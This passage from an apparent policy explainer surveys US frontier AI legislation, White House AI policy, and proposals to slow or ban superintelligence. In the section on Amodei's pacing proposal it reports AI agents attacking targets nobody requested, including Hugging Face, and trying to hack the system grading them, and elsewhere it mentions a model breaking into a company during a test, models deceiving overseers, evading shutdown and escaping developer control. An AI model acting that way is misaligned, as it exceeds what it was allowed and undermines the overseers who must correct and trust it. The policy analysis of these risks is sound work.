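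The bill does not mention AI that does AI research. A company would not have to tell anyone what share of its research its models were doing, or whether that share was rising. A verifier could raise the matter, because verifiers must issue an extra report within seven days if new capabilities undermine their last one. An emergency order would also cover any later model trained substantially on the outputs of a suspended one, which matters if models are helping to build their successors. But to issue one, the secretary would have to connect the research to an impending disaster of a particular size. Fast progress alone would not be grounds for an order, even if people were losing track of how the new models worked.

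The tiers leave a gap here as well. The laboratory with huge spending and no sales would not have to publish a safety plan or send quarterly summaries, and it would need a transparency report only when it released a model. A company that meant to keep its best models for its own research might be in much the same position.

The under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress will have to amend the law.

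### The Hawley–Blumenthal alternative

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run an evaluation program for advanced models, and developers would have to take part and hand over the information it needed. A company that refused could not release its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. The bill does not set a score that a model has to reach, and it is much narrower than the later bill to ban superintelligence.

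The choice between the two bills depends partly on who is more likely to find a problem. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and can use classified knowledge that a private verifier will never see, which is an advantage in assessing weapons risks. Private verifiers can change their methods faster, which Trahan's office gives as the reason for relying on them. They would also examine all of a company's practices, including what it does with models it never releases, whereas the senators' ban takes effect only when a company wants to deploy a model.

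The FRONTIER Act would not require any federal employee to test a model. Ball and Frazier's process for turning a CAISI finding into federal action would still start with a company's consent. Congress could combine the approaches, using federal testing for weapons and cyber risks and private verifiers for other risks, and neither bill prevents this.

### Would audits become licensing?

People who favor light rules worry that a duty to be audited will turn into a duty to get permission. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, and parts of the FRONTIER Act lend that skepticism some support. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. This requirement is closer in substance to car registration than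 to the license it resembles, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one.

The verifiers are a more serious concern. They can't block a release, but a verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then shut it down. A careful company would therefore want its verifier to be satisfied before launching anything. The government also decides who may be a verifier, approves their methods, and must revoke a verifier's license if the models it passed turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. The risk of losing their licenses will make verifiers lean toward caution. Over time this could come to feel like licensing to the four or five companies involved, though they would be given reasons in writing.

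However, companies already face something like licensing, without being given written reasons. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, give Congress a copy within three days and publish any final version, safeguards that Anthropic did not get in June.

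The protection is weaker than it appears, for two reasons. First, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose a model for 45 days without a ruling on whether the order was justified. By comparison, Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18 days. Second, the exclusive procedure covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a lesser concern, such as foreigners' access to hacking tools, could presumably still send a private letter under export law. It would be strange to give a company more protection when officials think a catastrophe is coming than when they don't. The sponsors could fix this by widening the clause.

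### Is preemption too high a price?

The June draft drew opposition from both parties and from outside Congress. The political reform group Issue One called it "a free pass" for AI companies in its statement *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy*. The House Democrats' AI commission said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

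Bullock objected that a federal deal would keep states from passing future laws. He regards SB 53 and similar laws as a foundation, and expects stronger ones to become politically possible as the risks become harder to deny. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, a federal deal in 2026 might freeze policy at that year's level.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this. It overrides state rules only on the three things it regulates, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Child safety laws and the Texas law would probably survive, as would California's protection for whistleblowers, which is not on the list. Bullock changed his mind and called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws.

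But the sponsors dropped the three-year limit when they narrowed the scope. The draft would have required Congress to revisit the subject around 2029. The bill would instead bar states indefinitely from writing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits or incidents, unless Congress let them.

Timing is another problem. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that preemption would start at once while the audit system could take years. The bill's own deadlines support this. Safety plans would be due a year after enactment. Licensed verifiers would come later still, because officials have up to six months to write the licensing rules and companies have a year from the first license to hire a verifier. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own laws. AVERI, an AI auditing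 institute, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. That change would be easy to make, and it is hard to see what the sponsors would lose by it.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes an easily missed legal risk. A court that strikes down one part of a statute normally leaves the rest in force, and the June draft had no clause linking its federal safety duties to its ban on state laws. An AI company could argue that compulsory safety reports violate the First Amendment. If it won, the federal duties would disappear while the ban on state laws remained. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections addresses this risk.

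Those defects aside, the trade looks good for safety compared with current state laws. The federal duties match or exceed the state ones on nearly every point except whistleblowers, and no state can order a company to stop using a model internally. The trade looks worse if Congress passes a single AI safety law and then neglects it for a decade, which is a reasonable fear given its record on technology. The under secretary's power to update the minimum requirements for safety plans offers some protection, but a hostile or indifferent administration could leave them weak, and states could not step in.

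### Where the bills stand

Congress has not passed any of these bills, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released it as a draft for comment, and the FRONTIER Act kept its frontier provisions. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its commerce and science committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again.

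They would be bargaining in a Congress that Democrats control. Trahan's November proposal to let states keep stricter laws would meet safety advocates' main objection, but it would also remove most of the uniformity that Obernolte wanted in exchange for agreeing to the federal duties.

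## The case that federal policy neglects the gravest risks

The FRONTIER Act would take some power from the states and create federal safety duties in exchange. Many safety advocates think the White House has asked Congress only to limit the states' power, not to create the federal duties. They mainly fear disasters that a country might not recover from, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Still, their reviews of the administration's documents have varied considerably, and some were more favorable than their general outlook would suggest.

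### Praise for the Action Plan, rejection of the Framework

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and takes seriously the possibility that it will cause human extinction. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he called the July 2025 plan far better than he had expected. He liked its proposals on evaluating models and on giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. He was also "pleasantly surprised" that it included a research program on interpretability and control at all.

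Most of Mowshowitz's objections were that a proposal lacked enforcement or that the plan left something out. The White House opened the plan by promising that winning the AI race "will" bring a golden age, and he complained that this did not allow for anything going wrong. He thinks the AIs themselves are most likely to win the race. He was glad that CAISI would evaluate Chinese models, but wanted it to look at more than whether they repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

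The White House wanted agencies to count "burdensome" state AI laws against a state when awarding AI funding, but he couldn't tell which laws it meant. He had no complaint if it meant laws on algorithmic discrimination and would leave New York's RAISE Act alone, but he was worried that it might mean any state rule at all. Trump largely settled the question in December 2025, when he told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make developers disclose information.

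By the time the National Policy Framework came out in March 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz had turned against the administration's approach. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, he still praised the framework's section on free speech and welcomed the White House's acceptance that Congress should make policy by passing laws. But he wrote that he couldn't support even a strong version of the proposal, because it "overrides state laws in the most important places" and replaces them with almost nothing. He saw it as largely an attempt to kill California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An exception for state laws on frontier risks, in an otherwise well-written bill, might have been enough to win his support.

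The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reached a similar verdict in *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026). The center argues that the Framework is not simply deregulatory, since five of its seven parts ask for new federal action. It finds deregulation only in frontier model development, where the White House wants to stop states from regulating without giving the job to anyone else. The center expects this to create a "governance vacuum" on help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and uncontrollable models. It concedes that these risks may still be hypothetical, but worries that only industry standards would remain, and that a few chief executives could drop them whenever they liked.

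### Mixed views of the June order and the Accord

Reviewers of Executive Order 14409 disagreed partly because they compared it with different things. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* compared it with Trump's first day back in office, when he revoked Biden's order, and concluded that capable models turn even committed opponents of regulation into "begrudging regulators". Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also saw a shift toward federal oversight. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the order with the licensing regime that officials had briefly considered that spring, and found "little appetite to regulate". Both readings are right, because the administration had moved a long way since January 2025 but had stopped well short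 of a binding rule.

The industry responded more favorably. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* includes statements from Anthropic and from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both of which call the order an important step.

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, and that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Unlike the companies at the meeting, safety advocates do not know what the framework contains.

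Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution), similarly objects that the Accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu summed up the White House's message to them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Safety advocates do not oppose voluntary commitments on principle. When seven companies accepted Biden's commitments in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, strongly supported them. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the center called such commitments essential and hoped they would lead to binding ones. Three years later, in the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained the voluntary commitments that six companies had made in the Accord. The same issue, *AISN #83*, covered a new campaign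 for an international agreement to slow AI down. On the center's own terms, the trouble with the Accord is that the federal government has returned to voluntary commitments without having adopted binding ones. The Accord does at least touch on loss of control, through its clause on models entering other people's systems.

### The argument that nobody could require evidence of safety

The main argument against the Framework is that some of the worst risks arise while a company is developing a model, when sector regulators usually have no authority over it. The Framework would create no federal duty at that stage and would stop states from creating one, so nobody in government could require a company to show that its model was safe. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post put this most starkly, writing that the Framework prohibits any means of verification at every level of government.

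The claim about sector regulators describes their authority correctly, but governments can reduce some risks without regulating development. For example, the Action Plan's rule on screening orders for genetic material could stop some attempts to make a pathogen, no matter which model gave the advice. A hospital that patches its software is safer from hackers, whether or not they use AI. Regulators also have some indirect influence, because a bank supervisor could press banks to buy only models that have passed certain tests.

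These measures don't address a model that escapes its developer's control during training or internal use, because there may be no customer for a regulator to instruct and no supplier to screen the order. The claim that federal policy neglects the gravest risks is therefore strongest for loss of control and weakest for biological misuse. This is awkward for advocates because there is less evidence for the risk of loss of control than for that of biological misuse.

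The White House asked Congress not to create a *new* federal rulemaking body. Congress could follow that advice and still let an existing agency, the Commerce Department, demand test results from developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights therefore goes slightly too far when it complains that the Framework "forecloses that debate before it begins". Still, giving Commerce this power would go against the spirit of the Framework, in which existing regulators deal with particular applications and industry writes the standards.

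The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the Framework is not binding, so the states have not lost any authority yet and the regulatory vacuum is still a proposal.

The loss would also be smaller than the reader's comment suggests, because neither California nor New York requires proof of safety today, and the United States has no system of safety tests to abolish. If Congress overrode the two states' laws, the public could no longer see how companies judge themselves, and a company could break its own safety plan without a penalty. Those losses would matter, and they would be hard to reverse because Congress so rarely passes AI laws.

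### Does the national security sentence count?

Mowshowitz saw a partial exception in one sentence of the Framework, which asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies understand frontier models and have plans to "mitigate potential concerns". He welcomed the idea and thought the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had shown how badly officials needed the knowledge, but he had "zero expectation" that they would use it to deal seriously with the important risks.

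He was too pessimistic about the next few months. Within eleven weeks of the Framework's publication, Trump ordered the National Security Agency and others to measure the cyber abilities of frontier models and to arrange early access to the strongest ones. The order, which didn't need Congress, is close to what the sentence describes.

The sentence is a fair answer to anyone who accuses the White House of ignoring frontier models. But it is about what agencies know, so it does not answer the vacuum argument, which is that the White House left developers without duties. If government testers found a model deceiving the people who oversee it, they could tell the developer and the president. The sentence would not let them order the developer to fix the model or to prove that it had been fixed. Officials might improvise, as they did in June with export controls, but that power came from a trade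 statute and would exist whether or not Congress acted on the Framework.

### Do liability and criminal law fill the gap?

Another reader asked Mowshowitz whether any existing law could be interpreted to forbid building a technology that its makers can't reliably stop from killing everyone. No existing law explicitly forbids this. The closest is ordinary negligence law, which makes careless people pay for the damage they cause. Courts can sometimes forbid a dangerous activity in advance, but they usually require the plaintiff to show that harm is very likely, which would be very hard without evidence that no one has the legal power to demand.

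Liability works mainly after the harm, and, as already described, it is limited when victims are not customers or damages exceed what a company can pay. The Framework might weaken it further. It recommends that states not penalize developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", which Mowshowitz reads as complete immunity, however negligent the developer was. Congress would have to choose between that reading, the broadest, and a narrower one that would bar fines and prosecutions for what a user did but let victims sue over the developer's own negligence.

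The clause would have the least effect in the scenario that most worries Mowshowitz, in which a model does damage by itself, with no criminal directing it. The developer would then have no third party to blame, and a court could hold it responsible in the ordinary way, as long as the courts still functioned and the company was still solvent.

Criminal law mostly targets people other than those who pose the gravest risks. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the June order's instruction to prioritize hacking cases also covers people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. This may deter an American with a career to lose, but it will do little about a hacker working for a foreign government. Hacking offenses generally require intent, so prosecutors would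 struggle to charge a developer whose model broke into a company during a badly designed test, as one did in the summer of 2026. Prosecutors also can't make a company produce a safety assessment for a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### Is silence a decision?

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says of the Framework's lack of frontier rules that "silence itself is a policy choice". One defense is that the Framework is a four-page outline and has to leave out most things. It may have left the rules for Congress to write, or omitted them because the Action Plan was thought to have dealt with the subject already.

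That defense is weak for transparency. The White House's request to Congress covered grants to small businesses and scams against the elderly, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Officials also knew of the idea, because Trump had asked the Federal Communications Commission three months earlier to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. His advisers left any such standard out of their request. They also opposed a new federal rulemaker and asked Congress to bar state rules on development, so they must at least have noticed the gap this would leave.

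None of the administration's main documents mentions AI self-improvement, even to reject a rule about it, and there is no sign that officials considered the subject and set it aside. When the White House wanted Congress to leave a question alone, as with copyright, it said so. It is more likely that nobody, or nobody with influence, raised self-improvement. An unintended omission is easier to correct than a deliberate decision, and the report on "model control and accountability" that the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned would be a natural place to correct this one.

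### Three complaints that need different answers

Advocates often conflate three complaints, although no document warrants all of them: that it omits a risk, that it stops others from addressing that risk, and that it treats one risk as the only one.

| | What it omits | Whether it stops others from acting | Whether it treats cyber risk as the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Duties on developers; self-improvement | It puts some financial pressure on states | No, it also covers biological and chemical weapons |
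| National Policy Framework | Testing, transparency, incident reports, loss of control, self-improvement | Yes, it would bar states from regulating development | No, it names no particular frontier risk |
| Executive Order 14409 | Biological risk and loss of control in its model reviews | No | Yes, in choosing which models to review |
| The Accord | Self-improvement; any federal access to models | No | No, it also covers biological and chemical risks |

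The administration responds that it left out binding rules on purpose. According to Columbia Gorge News, it continues to argue that restrictive safety barriers could hamper innovation. The newspaper adds, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, that most efforts to manage AI risks around the world are also largely voluntary, including the European Union's Code of Practice. The European comparison supports the administration less than it seems to. Companies may choose whether to sign the European code, but the code is a way of meeting duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory, while the Accord is not tied to any similar legal duties.

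Officials can also say that they haven't finished. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to give the Accord legal force. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for a moratorium on state laws, responded to the June order by saying that Congress must now "address catastrophic risk without ceding ground to China". This is only talk so far, but it shows why omission is the least serious of the complaints. Others can supply what is missing, as California did, as long as nobody blocks them.

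Federal preemption would keep states from addressing these risks themselves. In June, Roll Call quoted two safety advocates on the draft of the Great American AI Act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group has supported the administration before, welcoming its changes to CAISI a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft they criticized does include real federal duties. The Framework does far worse by Steinhauser's test, because it would preempt all state regulation of AI development without providing any federal protection in its place.

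The administration replies that a patchwork of state laws is costly and slows innovation. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* attributes both reasons to Trump's December order. This argument is much weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, so Congress could preempt the many laws that burden start-ups and still make the exception Mowshowitz suggested.

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that AI safety was not the order's centerpiece and that the policy was "squarely focused on cybersecurity and national security". This criticism is accurate for the order but unfair to federal policy as a whole, because CAISI's voluntary testing also covers biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Officials can also point to the stronger evidence for cyber risk.

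They have a better reply, which they don't seem to have made. A model trying to escape from its developer would probably need to hack its way out, so a cyber benchmark measures one of the abilities that make loss of control possible. But it doesn't measure whether a model would try to escape, or other dangerous abilities such as skill at AI research.

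## The case for slowing or prohibiting frontier development

A company could publish a candid safety plan, pass its audits, report every incident and still build a system it cannot control. Some critics of federal policy therefore want the government to slow frontier development or forbid part of it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the whole industry to slow down. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted an international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence.

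### Why disclosure might not be enough

The argument starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how a model produces its output, which is the problem behind the Action Plan's interpretability research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) adds that nobody can be sure how a model will act in an unfamiliar situation. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, but may have no way to tell whether the model is safe.

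If people permanently lost control to an AI more capable than they are, they could not learn from the failure the way investigators learn from a plane crash.

Competition makes it hard for any company to stop alone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Amodei said something similar a month later, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If both meant it, a rule that bound everyone would let them pause, which neither will do alone.

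Nobody can measure how large the risk is, but the MIRI researchers cite a 2023 survey of opinion in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The argument does not depend on a risk as high as 10 percent. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already guard strictly against dangers, such as nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

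### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders first tried to slow AI in March 2026, when he proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. His draft (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes a call by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The bill that he and Casar unveiled on 23 September goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently.

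*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that meets either of two definitions. The first covers a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

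The word "match" would extend the ban to AI that was only as capable as people, but it may have been dropped from the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) both describe the version unveiled three weeks after the summary as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability.

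The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The ban is meant to stop development before a system becomes uncontrollable, because it would be useless afterwards.

Other advanced AI would face a pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage, presumably including internal deployment. They would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

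The pause is temporary, but its length would depend on the administration. A president who disliked AI could prolong it for years by leaving the department without staff or rules, and one who liked AI could end it quickly with weak rules.

A person who violated or tried to evade the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar would make developers wait until officials were satisfied, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

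Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some safety advocates have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Banning self-improvement alone

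Casar has since proposed a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement. In November, he called it a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced a broader AI bill that would include a temporary ban on "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

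A ban on self-improvement has two advantages over a ban on superintelligence. Officials would not have to decide whether a system was smarter than people, and the rule would apply where the danger arises, inside a company's own research. Doctors and programmers could keep using the models they have.

It is hard to decide how much help from AI a ban on automated AI research should allow. Developers already use models to build newer ones, so a ban on all such help would outlaw ordinary coding tools in AI laboratories. If Congress banned only research with no human involved, a company could comply by paying someone to approve each step without understanding it. Legislators would need a test between the two, perhaps whether staff can still explain what changed from one model to the next.

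### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, though the evidence for this is mixed.

The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has unusual access to unreleased models, but he did not show how he arrived at the timing.

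Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to study for dangerous behavior. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies.
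2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

The first step matters most in practice, because a company's promise to go slowly means little if outsiders cannot see how fast it is going. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. His objection is a good criticism of Anthropic's voluntary commitment and a reason to support Amodei's request that governments make the step compulsory.

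The second step raises a problem with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". An agreement to slow down could protect whichever company is ahead, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. The government could reduce this danger by setting the limits itself, so that companies need not negotiate them with one another.

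Amodei moved in that direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and slower frontier progress overall. Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. With a speed limit, officials would not have to separate lawful from unlawful help by AI, but they would need a reliable way to measure progress.

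### An international halt

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

The coalition would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold at which California's law applies. The researchers estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

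Verification would rely mainly on tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

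An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. They would need only about a week to reach the level that requires approval, so the chip limit is much better at preventing large secret runs than medium-sized ones.

Limits on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. The proposal cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The coalition would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

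The halt would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest tests for this, such as whether the field of safety research has had years of success. Since no government was ready to sign in 2025, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Where the proposals differ

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's plan | MIRI agreement |
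|---|---|---|---|
| Where it would apply | United States first, with agreements abroad to follow | Anthropic first, then democracies, then other countries if possible | Worldwide, led by the United States and China |
| What would stop | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; other advanced AI until rules exist | Nothing permanently; progress would slow | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence |
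| Duration | Permanent ban, temporary pause | While safety work catches up | Until experts know how to build it safely, possibly decades |
| Who would check | A new federal department | Outside evaluators inside companies | National intelligence agencies and coalition inspectors |

The main disagreement is about whether more time would let companies build very powerful AI safely. Amodei thinks it would, and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The MIRI researchers think solving the problem may take decades and that nobody should bet on doing it sooner. If Amodei is right, many people whom better medicine could have saved would die because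 of a long halt, but if he is wrong, a slower pace would only delay the disaster.

### Definitions that catch existing models

Reason argues that AI already in use has the traits that Sanders and Casar want to ban. This is hard to dispute for deception, since a model that can write convincing dialogue for a dishonest character can also produce lies that would fool a real person. Similarly, a model that can explain how vaccines work has some information about pathogens. The main definition has a similar problem because it does not specify whether "human" performance means an average person's or a leading expert's. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain".

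Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors could also argue that they want officials to act on early signs of danger, and that developers could remove a dangerous ability under supervision. But a developer facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance which models are illegal. Congress could improve the definition by specifying how much practical help with a weapon is too much, or by banning models that deceive their overseers in tests instead of all models able to deceive.

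### Secret projects and better algorithms

One objection to a ban is that it might push development into hiding. The MIRI researchers answer that large data centers are hard to hide, and that so few people have the skills for frontier research, thousands or tens of thousands, that governments could monitor them. They concede that a new method needing far less computing power could make this monitoring fail with little warning.

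AI that does research is an even bigger problem for this plan, because monitoring researchers will not reveal what a model discovers by itself. Scher and colleagues say governments should stop development before such systems exist, since afterwards they would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. If Amodei is right about the summer of 2026, some of the time for doing this has already passed.

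Closer surveillance would also give governments powers they could abuse. The MIRI researchers accept this but think it is less dangerous than leaving superintelligence to a company, where one to ten people might control it. That comparison is convincing only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon.

### China and the cost of stopping alone

Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long wanted a federal AI agency, opposes the Sanders–Casar ban because it is permanent and unilateral. He accepts, however, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary.

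Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to slow other countries. A domestic pause might show China that the United States was serious, but it might also leave American negotiators with less to offer, since the country would already have stopped development. Congress could avoid this by making the pause take effect only when China accepted a similar one, but then development would continue while the two governments talked.

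Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration has nonetheless taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei noted approvingly. A hotline is far less intrusive than foreign inspectors in American data centers, which the MIRI agreement would require.

Enforcement would be harder still. The MIRI plan begins with diplomacy and sanctions, then allows countries to use "other means at their disposal", which could include sabotage or military force. A coalition might credibly threaten a small country with these, but it could not threaten China or the United States without risking nuclear war, so the halt would last only as long as both governments supported it.

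## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development partly because he thinks AI has begun to speed it up. People who agree with him may be making any of three claims. The most modest is assistance, that AI helps people do AI research faster. The second is automation, that AI could do nearly all of that research by itself. The third is acceleration, that each improvement would then arrive sooner than the last, which would make recursive self-improvement (RSI) rapid.

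Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. A company could get ten times as much code from its models and still need people to decide what to build. Progress could also slow down after a company automated every research job, because the easy discoveries had run out.

### When the loop would accelerate

Economists have a simple model of research that helps here. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then:

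growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is lower, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software amounts to more or better researchers on the same chips, so E rises in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives:

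growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β. Every improvement raises the growth rate of progress when r is above 1 and lowers it when r is below 1.

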